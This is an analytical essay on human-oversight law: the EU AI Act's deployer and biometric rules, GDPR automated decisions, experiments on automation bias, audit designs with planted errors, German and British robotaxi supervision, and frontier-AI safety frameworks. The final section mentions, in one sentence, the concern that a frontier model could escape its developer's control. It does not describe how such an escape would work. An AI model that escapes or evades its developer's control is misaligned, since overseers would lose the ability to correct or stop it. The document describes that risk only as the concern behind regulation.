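Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This is a loose role rule because it names no job title, headcount or examination and leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff. "Support" could be read to include enough time per file, but the article does not limit how many files one person may handle.

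Deployers have other duties that would help an inspector. They must keep any of the system's automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them.

A bank that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial law is treated as having met the Act's basic duty to monitor an AI system. Much of the monitoring therefore relies on arrangements that were not written for AI. The bank must still appoint competent overseers.

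Appointing an overseer is the easiest part of the requirement to fake. Companies asked for proof of oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. A chart shows that somebody has the job, but not whether she sees the applicant's payslips or has ever reversed a refusal.

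The Act originally required providers and deployers of all AI systems to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, now requires them only to take measures to support it, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent, so the bank could not rely on the softer wording for its credit officers.

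### Two people for a face match

Article 14 sets a minimum number of human overseers only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

How much the second checker adds depends on whether the two people check "separately". Suppose each would catch half of all false matches. If they judge independently, they will both miss a quarter of them, so together they stop 75%. If the second checker goes along with the first one's approval, they stop 50%, the same as one person. Independent checking also rejects more true matches. If each checker wrongly rejects one true match in ten, together they will reject 19%.

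The Act's recital on this rule, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both checkers to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The operator has already seen the match, so she is a poor choice if the aim is two independent opinions.

The rule also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. This is a large exception, and a false match by the police can lead to someone being detained. A weaker safeguard still applies when police use systems that search recorded footage. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the output, and in a targeted search for a suspect they generally need authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours.

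### When the duties begin

These duties do not apply yet. The amendment postponed those for listed uses, such as hiring and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028. In the amendment's recitals, the European Union attributed the postponement to delays in producing technical standards and guidance and in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the Act.

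If a type and model of system was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, its provider can keep selling it without new duties until the provider significantly changes the design. A bank could therefore buy a loan-screening system in November 2027 whose provider never has to show that anyone can oversee it, unless the design changes significantly. Providers update AI systems often, so the exemption may not last, but they have a reason to argue that each update is minor. For systems intended for public authorities, Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, a law firm's summary, gives August 2030 as the deadline.

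The amendment also lets the European Commission limit the oversight requirement and some other requirements for products covered by safety laws that already give equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to decide which products qualify.

### The older rule on automated decisions

Until the new duties start, the EU's main general rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

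*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's local councils, explains that a human reviewer matters here in two ways. The reviewer's involvement helps determine whether a decision was "solely automated", and a company may separately need a reviewer to comply with data protection law. The first creates a bad incentive, because a company may escape Article 22 altogether by putting a person into the process, and the cheapest way to do that is to have someone click "approve".

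The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on this in April 2023, in a case brought by Uber drivers from Britain and Portugal whose accounts Uber had closed after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber argued that specialist staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic, and that Uber had given the drivers no chance to be heard and had not adequately explained the dismissals. The dismissals therefore counted as automated decisions, and Uber had to give the drivers information about how it had reached them.

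The court expected the company to show what the reviewers had contributed, much as under Colorado's new presumption. The Schufa judgment closes off another way to avoid the rules on automated decisions, because a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. But both rulings came after somebody had lost a job or a loan and gone to court.

Companies may also not realise that the rule applies to them. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions, without meaningful human involvement (Chambers, *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*). Thirty employers are too few to estimate how common this is.

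Britain has been loosening its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most solely automated decisions as long as the company offers safeguards, including human intervention, and keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Computer Weekly reported that Silkie Carlo, head of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the government's approach had "decimated" people's protections.

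The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026) that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" to count as meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a chief scientific adviser in the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs the power to act on that view in the time available.

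The committee also complained that AI developers can too easily pass liability to the organisations that use AI, which are often less able to spot the risks. The EU's split between provider and deployer is one way to address this, but the UK has not copied it. The committee asked for an AI bill and a single regulator. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without commitments.

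Article 22 and Article 14 also require different roles. Baum and Laux point out that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a person whose contribution is a necessary step in each decision, while Article 14 requires someone outside the process who is prepared and able to correct it. One credit officer could satisfy both on paper by signing each refusal and serving as the system's named overseer. But the overseer is supposed to notice when the person signing has stopped reading the files, and here she would be checking herself. Baum and Laux treat such double roles as a design problem for companies to solve.

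### What experiments show about overseers

Every role rule assumes that a suitable person, given the chance, will catch a useful share of errors. The American scholar Ben Green made the first full case against that assumption in 2022, after reviewing 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He divided them into those that restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does, those that stress the human's discretion, and those that require meaningful human input. As Crick recounts, Green argued that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies give false reassurance about flawed systems and can protect the agencies and vendors behind them from blame. He wanted agencies, before using an algorithm, to produce evidence that it was appropriate and that people could oversee it.

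Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, supports a similar view with an experiment in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors that 40 clinicians made with AI help. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, presents this as a failure of Article 14's requirement on automation bias.

The full results are more favorable to human oversight. Each clinician examined 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI system's diagnosis on the screen and once without it, in random order and at least two weeks apart. This produced 8,000 pairs of diagnoses. The researchers counted automation bias as any case where a clinician was right without the AI but gave its wrong answer when shown it. The table gives accuracy separately for the scans that the AI got right and those it got wrong.

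| | Scans the AI got right | Scans the AI got wrong | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of diagnoses | 90.9% | 9.1% | 100% |
| Clinicians correct without AI | 88% | 77% | 87.2% |
| Clinicians correct with AI | 99% | 67% | 96.4% |

The AI misled clinicians, whose accuracy on the cases it got wrong fell by ten points. But they still caught two-thirds of its mistakes and rarely changed its correct answers to wrong ones. Clinicians using the AI were right 96.4% of the time, compared with 90.9% for the AI alone and 87.2% for clinicians alone. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with the AI (132 of 290), but that share is large partly because total errors fell from about 1,020 without it. The AI led clinicians to correct about six wrong diagnoses for each correct one it led them to get wrong.

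Orthopaedic doctors without systematic training in sports medicine improved most, from 79.0% to 95.5%. The specialists, already at 96.5%, improved by less than two points. All of them had advantages that a busy reviewer may lack. Before the test, the researchers told them how accurate the AI was, showed them examples of its mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely. Each AI diagnosis also came with a confidence level. Even so, in interviews afterwards clinicians denied that the AI had misled them, so an auditor who asked whether they were aware of automation bias would have got reassuring answers.

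Another experiment came out much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced ones fell from 82% to 45.5%. (That this figure matches the one from the knee study is a coincidence.)

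The two studies differ in too many ways to credit the warnings and confidence levels for the difference in their results. Rating a mammogram on a scale is harder than spotting a torn ligament, and the mammogram figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so some of the drop may come from harder images. The mammogram study does show that experience helps but doesn't solve the problem, which matters for a law that relies on "competence".

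A provider also cannot count on explanations to protect the overseer from wrong AI advice. A 2024 experiment, described in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, compared local explanations, which highlight the part of the image that the AI relied on, with global ones, which compare the image with typical examples. When the AI's advice was correct, doctors were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Local explanations made doctors quicker to trust the AI whether or not its advice was correct. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians, deliberately biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection, according to *From model failure to system harm*.

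Withholding an AI's uncertain predictions seems to help. In the knee study, the AI did more harm than good on scans where it was unsure, and the researchers estimated that withholding its output in those cases would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. Nobody tested this with real clinicians. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) explored the same idea as a way to reduce unfair results for particular groups of patients, and found that withholding weak predictions can improve the joint performance of people and AI. A provider could build this into a product as one of the safeguards that Article 14 allows, and it would require no extra effort from a tired reviewer.

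Warnings may help too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which a warning made participants less likely to pick up the AI's bias, but the participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task.

AI help can also make no difference. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 people scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. They were right about whether to recommend a biopsy 69.8% of the time before seeing the AI's opinion and 69.2% after. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% across the people scanning, because each gave it different images. An overseer who supplies the system's data can cause the errors she is supposed to catch. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider field in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*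 and found mixed results, often without a clear reason.

Almost all this evidence comes from doctors reading images in short experiments, and it probably overstates how alert real overseers are. The AI was wrong on 9% of the knee scans and 30% of the later mammograms, so participants had plenty of reasons to stay alert. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a system rarely errs, and then miss the few errors it makes. Newer AI systems that write fluent, confident explanations might make people more deferential, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

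### Checklists and experiments

If results vary this much, a regulator can't assume that a bank's overseers are effective just because they have the right training. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check. An auditor can work through a checklist, or researchers can have the overseers do the task and measure how well they perform. The table compares the two methods for each ability in Article 14 and adds to the paper's examples.

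| Ability | Checklist item | What an experiment would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | The overseer has had training | Share of faults she notices |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Somebody has told her about it | How often she drops a right answer for the system's wrong one |
| Interpret the output | The manual explains the score | Whether she can tell a doubtful score from a firm one |
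| Override the output | Her job description gives her authority | Share of noticed errors she reverses |
| Stop the system | There is a stop button | Time from the start of a fault to a safe stop |

A checklist is inexpensive to follow, and every firm can see in advance what it has to do. But an office could meet all five items in the middle column and still catch no errors. The participants in the knee study would have met the item on automation bias, even though that bias led them to get 132 diagnoses wrong.

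Experiments measure whether human oversight is effective, as the Act requires, but they need people who can design studies and interpret the results. Langer and colleagues add that the findings may not carry over to other workplaces, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat a test when the system or the staff change. A small firm might give up a useful system rather than pay for an experiment. Langer and colleagues suggest using checklists first and adding an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. But a well-prepared firm will always get a clear answer from its checklist, so it would never have to run an experiment.

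Bauer points out that Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee a system effectively, while a regulator mostly sees procedure, such as a record that somebody attended training. According to Bauer, draft guidelines that the European Commission put out for consultation until June 2026 make clear that adding a person who can't in fact overturn a system's output does not stop the system from being high-risk. Inspectors still have to establish whether the person can overturn it.

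Bauer proposes that a firm selling AI-assisted work with human backup could promise in its contract to pay the client more than the client's loss if the backup fails. This would be expensive for a firm whose backup was fake. The proposal depends on courts enforcing such clauses, and Bauer knows of no court that has yet recognised the interest they would protect. It also would not help the loan applicant, who has no contract with the system's provider.

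Technical standards are meant to fill the gap. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are drafting a "trustworthiness framework" that covers human oversight, and the international bodies ISO and IEC are drafting separate guidance, numbered 42105. The European drafts matter more legally because, once the EU has published a reference to a finished European standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. If the standard is a checklist, a provider that ticks every item will be presumed to have an overseeable system, and the authorities will have to prove otherwise. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass, because a firm can always argue afterwards that it chose the best one available.

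### A test with planted errors

A standard could require hidden tests, in which a bank puts files with known errors into its credit officers' queue. These tests would cost much less than a laboratory study, but the bank would have to withdraw each planted file before it affected a real applicant. Most of the work is deciding how many files to plant.

Suppose a regulator would accept an office that catches 70% of errors but not one that catches 50%. A test with 20 planted errors would not reliably tell them apart. With a pass mark of 15, the weaker office would pass only 2% of the time, but the better one would fail more often than it passed. With 50 planted errors and a pass mark of 32, the weaker office would pass about 3% of the time and the better one about 86%.

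Comparing two arrangements, such as two screen designs, takes more, because both results are uncertain. With the usual allowances, a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and a 20% risk of missing a real one, the number of planted errors in each arrangement is

[1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 93

where 0.6 is the average of the two detection rates. Smaller differences get expensive quickly. To tell a 50% office from a 60% one, even against a fixed pass mark, the bank would need nearly 200 planted errors.

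These figures assume that the files are independent, but files checked by the same officer are not, since a careless officer misses many of them. If ten officers each get ten planted errors and each officer's results are weakly correlated (0.1), the bank needs about 1.9 times as many errors, or 95 instead of 50. Spreading the errors over more officers is better than giving each officer more.

The planted errors must also be rare, or the officers will become more alert than usual. If one file in 50 contains a planted error, a test with 100 planted errors needs 5,000 files. Reading them takes more than 400 hours at five minutes a file, but the officers would have done nearly all of that work anyway. The planted files add about eight hours of reading, plus the time to prepare them.

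Detection alone is a bad measure, because an officer who reversed every refusal would catch all the wrong ones. The bank should also plant refusals that are clearly right and count how many she overturns. For some files, it could ask for her decision before showing her the system's, then record whether she changes it. The review of thyroid diagnosis recommends keeping the first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, because together they show whether an officer didn't know the answer or knew it and gave way to the system.

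Running the test twice would help show whether the provider or the bank is at fault. The provider could test the system with trained and rested people before selling it, and the bank could repeat the test with its own staff on an ordinary workday. If the provider's testers catch 70% of the errors and the bank's officers catch 45%, the likely problem is the bank's workload or training. If the provider's testers also catch only 45%, hiring better officers might not solve the bank's problem, and the provider would find it hard to argue that people can oversee its system effectively.

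## Self-driving vehicles in Germany and Britain

The EU's AI Act lets a bank choose its own overseers and decide how many files each one handles. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving is far more specific. It requires every driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the self-driving system remotely and approve unusual manoeuvres. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires no such person. It makes companies responsible for an outcome, that self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The two laws cover similar robotaxis and shuttle buses, but hardly any vehicles run under either yet.

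### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany requires a supervisor partly because of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. The federal government explained in its bill for the law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), that the convention allows driverless vehicles only if a person can at least deactivate them, from any distance. The supervisor has to be an individual because the government thought a company's internal organisation might interfere with the duties.

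Under German law, the technical supervisor of a self-driving vehicle does not have to watch the road. When the vehicle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, for example because a light is stuck on red, it stops, proposes a manoeuvre and sends her the data she needs to decide whether to approve it. She must also assess the vehicle's fault signals, deactivate the system when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, and contact the passengers immediately if the vehicle enters a "minimal-risk state". In that state, it stops at the safest available place with its hazard lights on.

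An error therefore reaches the supervisor mainly when the vehicle detects that it needs help. If the software misclassifies a pedestrian as a shadow, it sends no signal. The bill allows this and requires the vehicle to handle sudden driving situations alone. The software can also overrule the supervisor, because it must stop rather than carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people.

The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the ordinance that implements the law, sets the detailed qualifications. A supervisor needs a degree or a state technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical, vehicle or electrical engineering, training from the vehicle's manufacturer, and a driving licence for that class of vehicle. The authority also checks the supervisor's criminal and driving records and disqualifies anyone with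 more than three penalty points.

An engineering degree is weak evidence that a supervisor can tell from camera pictures whether a lane is clear. The ordinance sets a better test for the supervisor's assistants, who must repeat the manufacturer's training at least once a year, ending with a practical examination that includes simulated malfunctions. They also need three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The requirements for the supervisor include no yearly examination, unlike the rules for nuclear operators.

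The industry association Bitkom objected to an earlier draft that also required formal technical qualifications from supporting staff, arguing in its *Stellungnahme Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung (AFGBV) des BMDV* (2022) that this would limit hiring without making anyone safer. The current text requires experience from assistants instead. Bitkom now also objects to the maintenance rules, which require the vehicle's keeper, usually the company running the service, to carry out a test drive every day and a full check every 90 days. Its *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) calls these requirements disproportionate because the vehicles constantly diagnose themselves.

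The law sets no limit on how many vehicles one person may supervise. The bill allows several, provided that she can still carry out her duties in each case. The authority that approves a service's operating area has to check the service's staffing and can add conditions at any time, so it could impose a ratio of vehicles to supervisors. Without one, a single engineer could formally supervise 300 vehicles while 15 assistants answer the vehicles' requests. She would then be closer to an accountable manager than to the operator the law describes.

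### Britain's standard and the companies behind it

The British Act places the main duty on an "authorised self-driving entity", the company that puts a vehicle forward for approval and is responsible for how it drives. If the vehicle travels with no responsible person inside, a licensed operator, which may be the same company, must also detect and deal with problems during the journey. The operator can use one remote worker per car or one per hundred, as long as the regulator grants the licence. The Act still requires one named role, an individual nominated by each company who is responsible for the safety information it gives the regulator and can be prosecuted if that information is false.

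"Careful and competent" is a vague standard, and a statement of safety principles is meant to make it usable. The government published a draft in June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. The draft has ten principles, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government decided that driving without human monitoring or control did not need its own principle, as Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains. That is reasonable for the vehicle, because the Act already defines self-driving as driving without such monitoring. But the quality of remote staff will therefore depend mostly on the operators' licence conditions.

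Those conditions are part of a wider set of rules that is unfinished. The government's call for evidence on how to run authorisation, data collection and enforcement closed on 5 March 2026. The government had not responded when the law firm Simmons & Simmons wrote *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, although the legal basis for taxi- and bus-style services had taken effect by then. According to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026), the full framework is expected in late 2027, and the principles will also guide a yearly evaluation of how the vehicles perform.

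### A car stopped across a tram line

Suppose a robotaxi with two passengers meets unexpected roadworks and stops with its rear wheels on a tram track. In 2022 a driverless car in San Francisco similarly held up a light-rail train for several minutes. The table shows what the German and British laws each require.

| | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The technical supervisor, or an assistant working for her | The licensed operator, through whatever staff it employs |
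| How fast | "Without delay", with no number of seconds | The Act sets no time, but licence conditions could |
| Who pays for injuries | The keeper's insurer, even if nobody was at fault | The car's insurer, which can then claim from the manufacturer |
| Who else answers | The supervisor if she was negligent, the manufacturer for a defect | The authorised company for the driving, the operator for the response |

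The German supervisor must approve a way off the track, reassure the passengers, make sure the car is not an obstacle and, if necessary, call the tram company or the police, all at the same time. Normally she must also find out why a vehicle stopped before she lets it continue. But if the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, the ordinance requires the keeper's staff to clear it from the road without delay, and she investigates afterwards from the stored data. The drafters evidently considered tram lines, or at least level crossings.

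The supervisor may have to pay damages if she negligently fails in these duties. But unlike a driver, she is not presumed to be at fault, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service. The keeper is normally liable for her mistakes too. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, point out that the law places its duties mainly on keepers, and that a private owner could hardly fulfil them. So although German law gives duties to an individual supervisor, a company will usually pay the damages.

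In Britain the regulator would first look at what the car did. If the car had broken traffic law or driven less safely than the standard demands, the regulator could order the authorised company to fix the software, fine it or withdraw the authorisation. If the car was right to stop but nobody answered its request for twenty minutes, the operator could lose its licence. Acting against the company suits a fault that affects a thousand cars, because only the company can correct it. German authorities can pursue the supervisor, but they can also revoke a vehicle's permit.

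Neither law specifies whether 30 seconds is an acceptable response time. A time limit would be easy to write and check, since the vehicle logs its requests. It would need to cover both answering the request and moving the car, because a worker can answer in three seconds and still take ten minutes to move the car.

### What remote staff have done so far

*Robotaxis in Deutschland* (Kizilirmak, 2026) reports that more than 8,000 robotaxis operate commercially in over 20 cities, in countries such as the United States and China. The useful evidence on remote staff comes from the American services, and the companies supplied most of the figures.

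Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, said in November 2023 that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Its cars were receiving help 2 to 4% of the time, and staff answered 98% of requests within three seconds. An assistant would be busy for 18 minutes of every hour with 15 cars needing help 2% of the time, and for 48 minutes with 20 cars needing help 4% of the time, which leaves little spare time. Waymo, the largest American service, told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, though not all the cars are on the road at once.

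These averages are reassuring only when cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could cross dark junctions, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm first. So many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars with 50 assistants, if 500 cars request help at once and each request takes 30 seconds, the last car waits about five minutes. The German test of whether a supervisor can meet her duties "in the individual case" would be hardest to pass on such a day. A regulator who looked only at an ordinary day would have approved the staffing.

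Remote workers can also introduce errors. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped near a school bus that was letting children on or off. According to the early findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's system prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car, which had been right to stop, drove past the bus. The mistake resembles the loan reviewer's wrongful reversals, except that the remote assistant had seconds to decide.

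Remote staff had no chance to help when a Cruise robotaxi injured a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. Another car had struck her and thrown her into the path of the robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision and then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about six metres. Engineers design such manoeuvres to reduce risk. A supervisor under German law would have had the power to deactivate the car, but the event took seconds and the software did not request help. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit that month.

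These cases favour the British approach in one respect, because the Cruise accident was a failure of design, which a duty on the company directly covers. The other two were failures of staffing and judgement, which a good role rule might prevent if it required spare capacity and regular tests with realistic pictures. A German supervisor's engineering degree would not have helped in either of those two cases.

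### Crash rates as the measure of success

Driving has better data on outcomes than lending or health insurance, because police and insurers record crashes whether or not anyone complains. In 2025, Waymo researchers reported that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, the company's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

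Waymo was involved in both studies, but the gaps are too large to be explained by small choices in the method. The studies are good evidence that these cars injure fewer people than average drivers do in the American cities where the cars operate. But they measure the cars and the remote staff together, so they don't show how much the remote staff contributed.

The figures are less useful on deaths, which are rare. Britain has about five road deaths for every billion vehicle miles. If a fleet had the same death rate, its chance of driving m miles without a death would be e^(−5m/1,000,000,000). This falls to 5% at about 600 million miles, so a company's cars would need to drive that far without a death to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that they have a lower death rate than average. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take 12 years. The software would change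 many times in that period, and an old version's record is only limited evidence of a new one's safety. A regulator will have to rely on injuries and less serious crashes, and assume deaths follow the same pattern.

The British Act requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes drunk, exhausted and speeding drivers. Suppose, hypothetically, that human drivers cause an average of 300 injury crashes per billion miles, but careful and competent ones cause 200. A robotaxi fleet that causes 250 would make the roads safer but still fail the test. Nobody records which drivers were careful on the days they did not crash, so the figure for careful and competent drivers can only be an estimate, and companies and regulators have reason to argue over it.

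Crash statistics would also miss the car on the tram line if no tram hit it, so a fleet could have an excellent safety record and still block trams and fire engines every week. The British yearly evaluation would need to count blockages and slow responses separately from crashes. German law already requires keepers to store the number and times of approved manoeuvres and to save data whenever the supervisor intervenes, and these records would be useful for such a count.

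### Two laws with almost no vehicles

In April 2026 the German motor transport authority told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages that no vehicle in the country had an operating permit for driverless use. Kizilirmak attributes the slow start to Germany's deliberate series of approvals, and the parliamentary paper reports that industry mostly blames the lack of common international rules. Neither explanation singles out the technical supervisor. Most German projects are still trials, and new ones are starting. Informationsdienst Wissenschaft's *Erprobungsgenehmigung für automatisiertes Shuttle auf öffentlicher Straße* (2026) announced a test permit for a shuttle in November. But the ordinance requires a technical supervisor to be physically present during such trials, so they provide little evidence about remote supervision.

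Britain has even less experience. An older law from 2018 let ministers list vehicles as automated, but Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that the list was still empty. It is too early to know whether British regulators will withdraw an authorisation from a company that employs thousands of people, or whether German authorities will ask how many cars each supervisor handles.

Waymo may provide the first direct comparison. It plans to open a commercial service in Munich towards the end of 2027, and it has announced one for London. If both go ahead, the same company will run similar cars under German law, which requires a qualified supervisor, and British law, which requires a safe result. Munich and London differ in their streets, weather and traffic, so a gap in crash rates would be hard to attribute to the law. Staffing would be easier to compare. If Waymo used the same remote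 centre and the same number of cars per worker for both cities, the German requirement would have changed little beyond the workers' formal qualifications.

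## Safety frameworks and risk reports for frontier AI models

Crash records can show whether robotaxis injure fewer people than human drivers do, but nobody has comparable figures for the worst harms that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, might cause. Legislators worry that such a model could escape its developer's control or help someone build a biological weapon, and neither has happened. The laws therefore mostly require each developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, which describes how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. By late 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each had one, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI.

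### Three sets of rules

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act gives little detail, so in July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying. The drafters assumed that its safety chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

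Under that chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, a company sorts each risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. It must justify why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin. It may develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. This is an outcome duty, but the company sets its own test of whether its controls are enough. For oil companies in British waters, which also choose their own controls, the law sets that test.

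The code's rules on roles are more detailed than Article 26's loose duty to appoint competent overseers. A company complies if a board committee oversees the risks, the executives who run research or products manage those risks, and a separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products, monitors the work. Somebody such as the head of audit must assure the board that the arrangement works. The company must give all these people suitable staff, money, information and computing power. This resembles a British bank's responsibilities map, but no regulator vets the people in these roles, and the code does not make them personally liable.

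California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mostly management-based. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework and comply with it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law also bans false statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The framework must cover "internal governance practices", but the company does not have to name anyone.

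The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required them to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and replaced much of the text with wording close to California's. The act applies from January 2027, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee it.

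| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management-based | Framework, reviewed at least yearly, and a report on each model | Published framework and a report on each model | Published framework, close to California's |
| Role | Board, executive, monitoring and audit responsibilities | Governance practices of the company's choice | Close to California's |
| Outcome | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable by the company's own criteria | None | Dropped before signature |
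| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

None of the three requires a regulator's approval before a company releases a model. Under the EU code, the company gives its report to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on sale, or sometimes up to 15 business days later. The office might start reading the report on launch day. This is closer to the American SEMS rule for offshore drilling than to the British safety case.

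A company can also rewrite its framework. In October 2026, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that its models were safe enough. He added that the company had written a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, with nothing binding on its internal use of models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). That is a fair reason when the models change every few months, but a law that holds a company to its own framework is only as strict as the latest version. SB 53 requires a company to publish a justification when it materially changes its framework, but does not require anyone to accept that justification.

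### What the EU can do since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can now evaluate the models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. Under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

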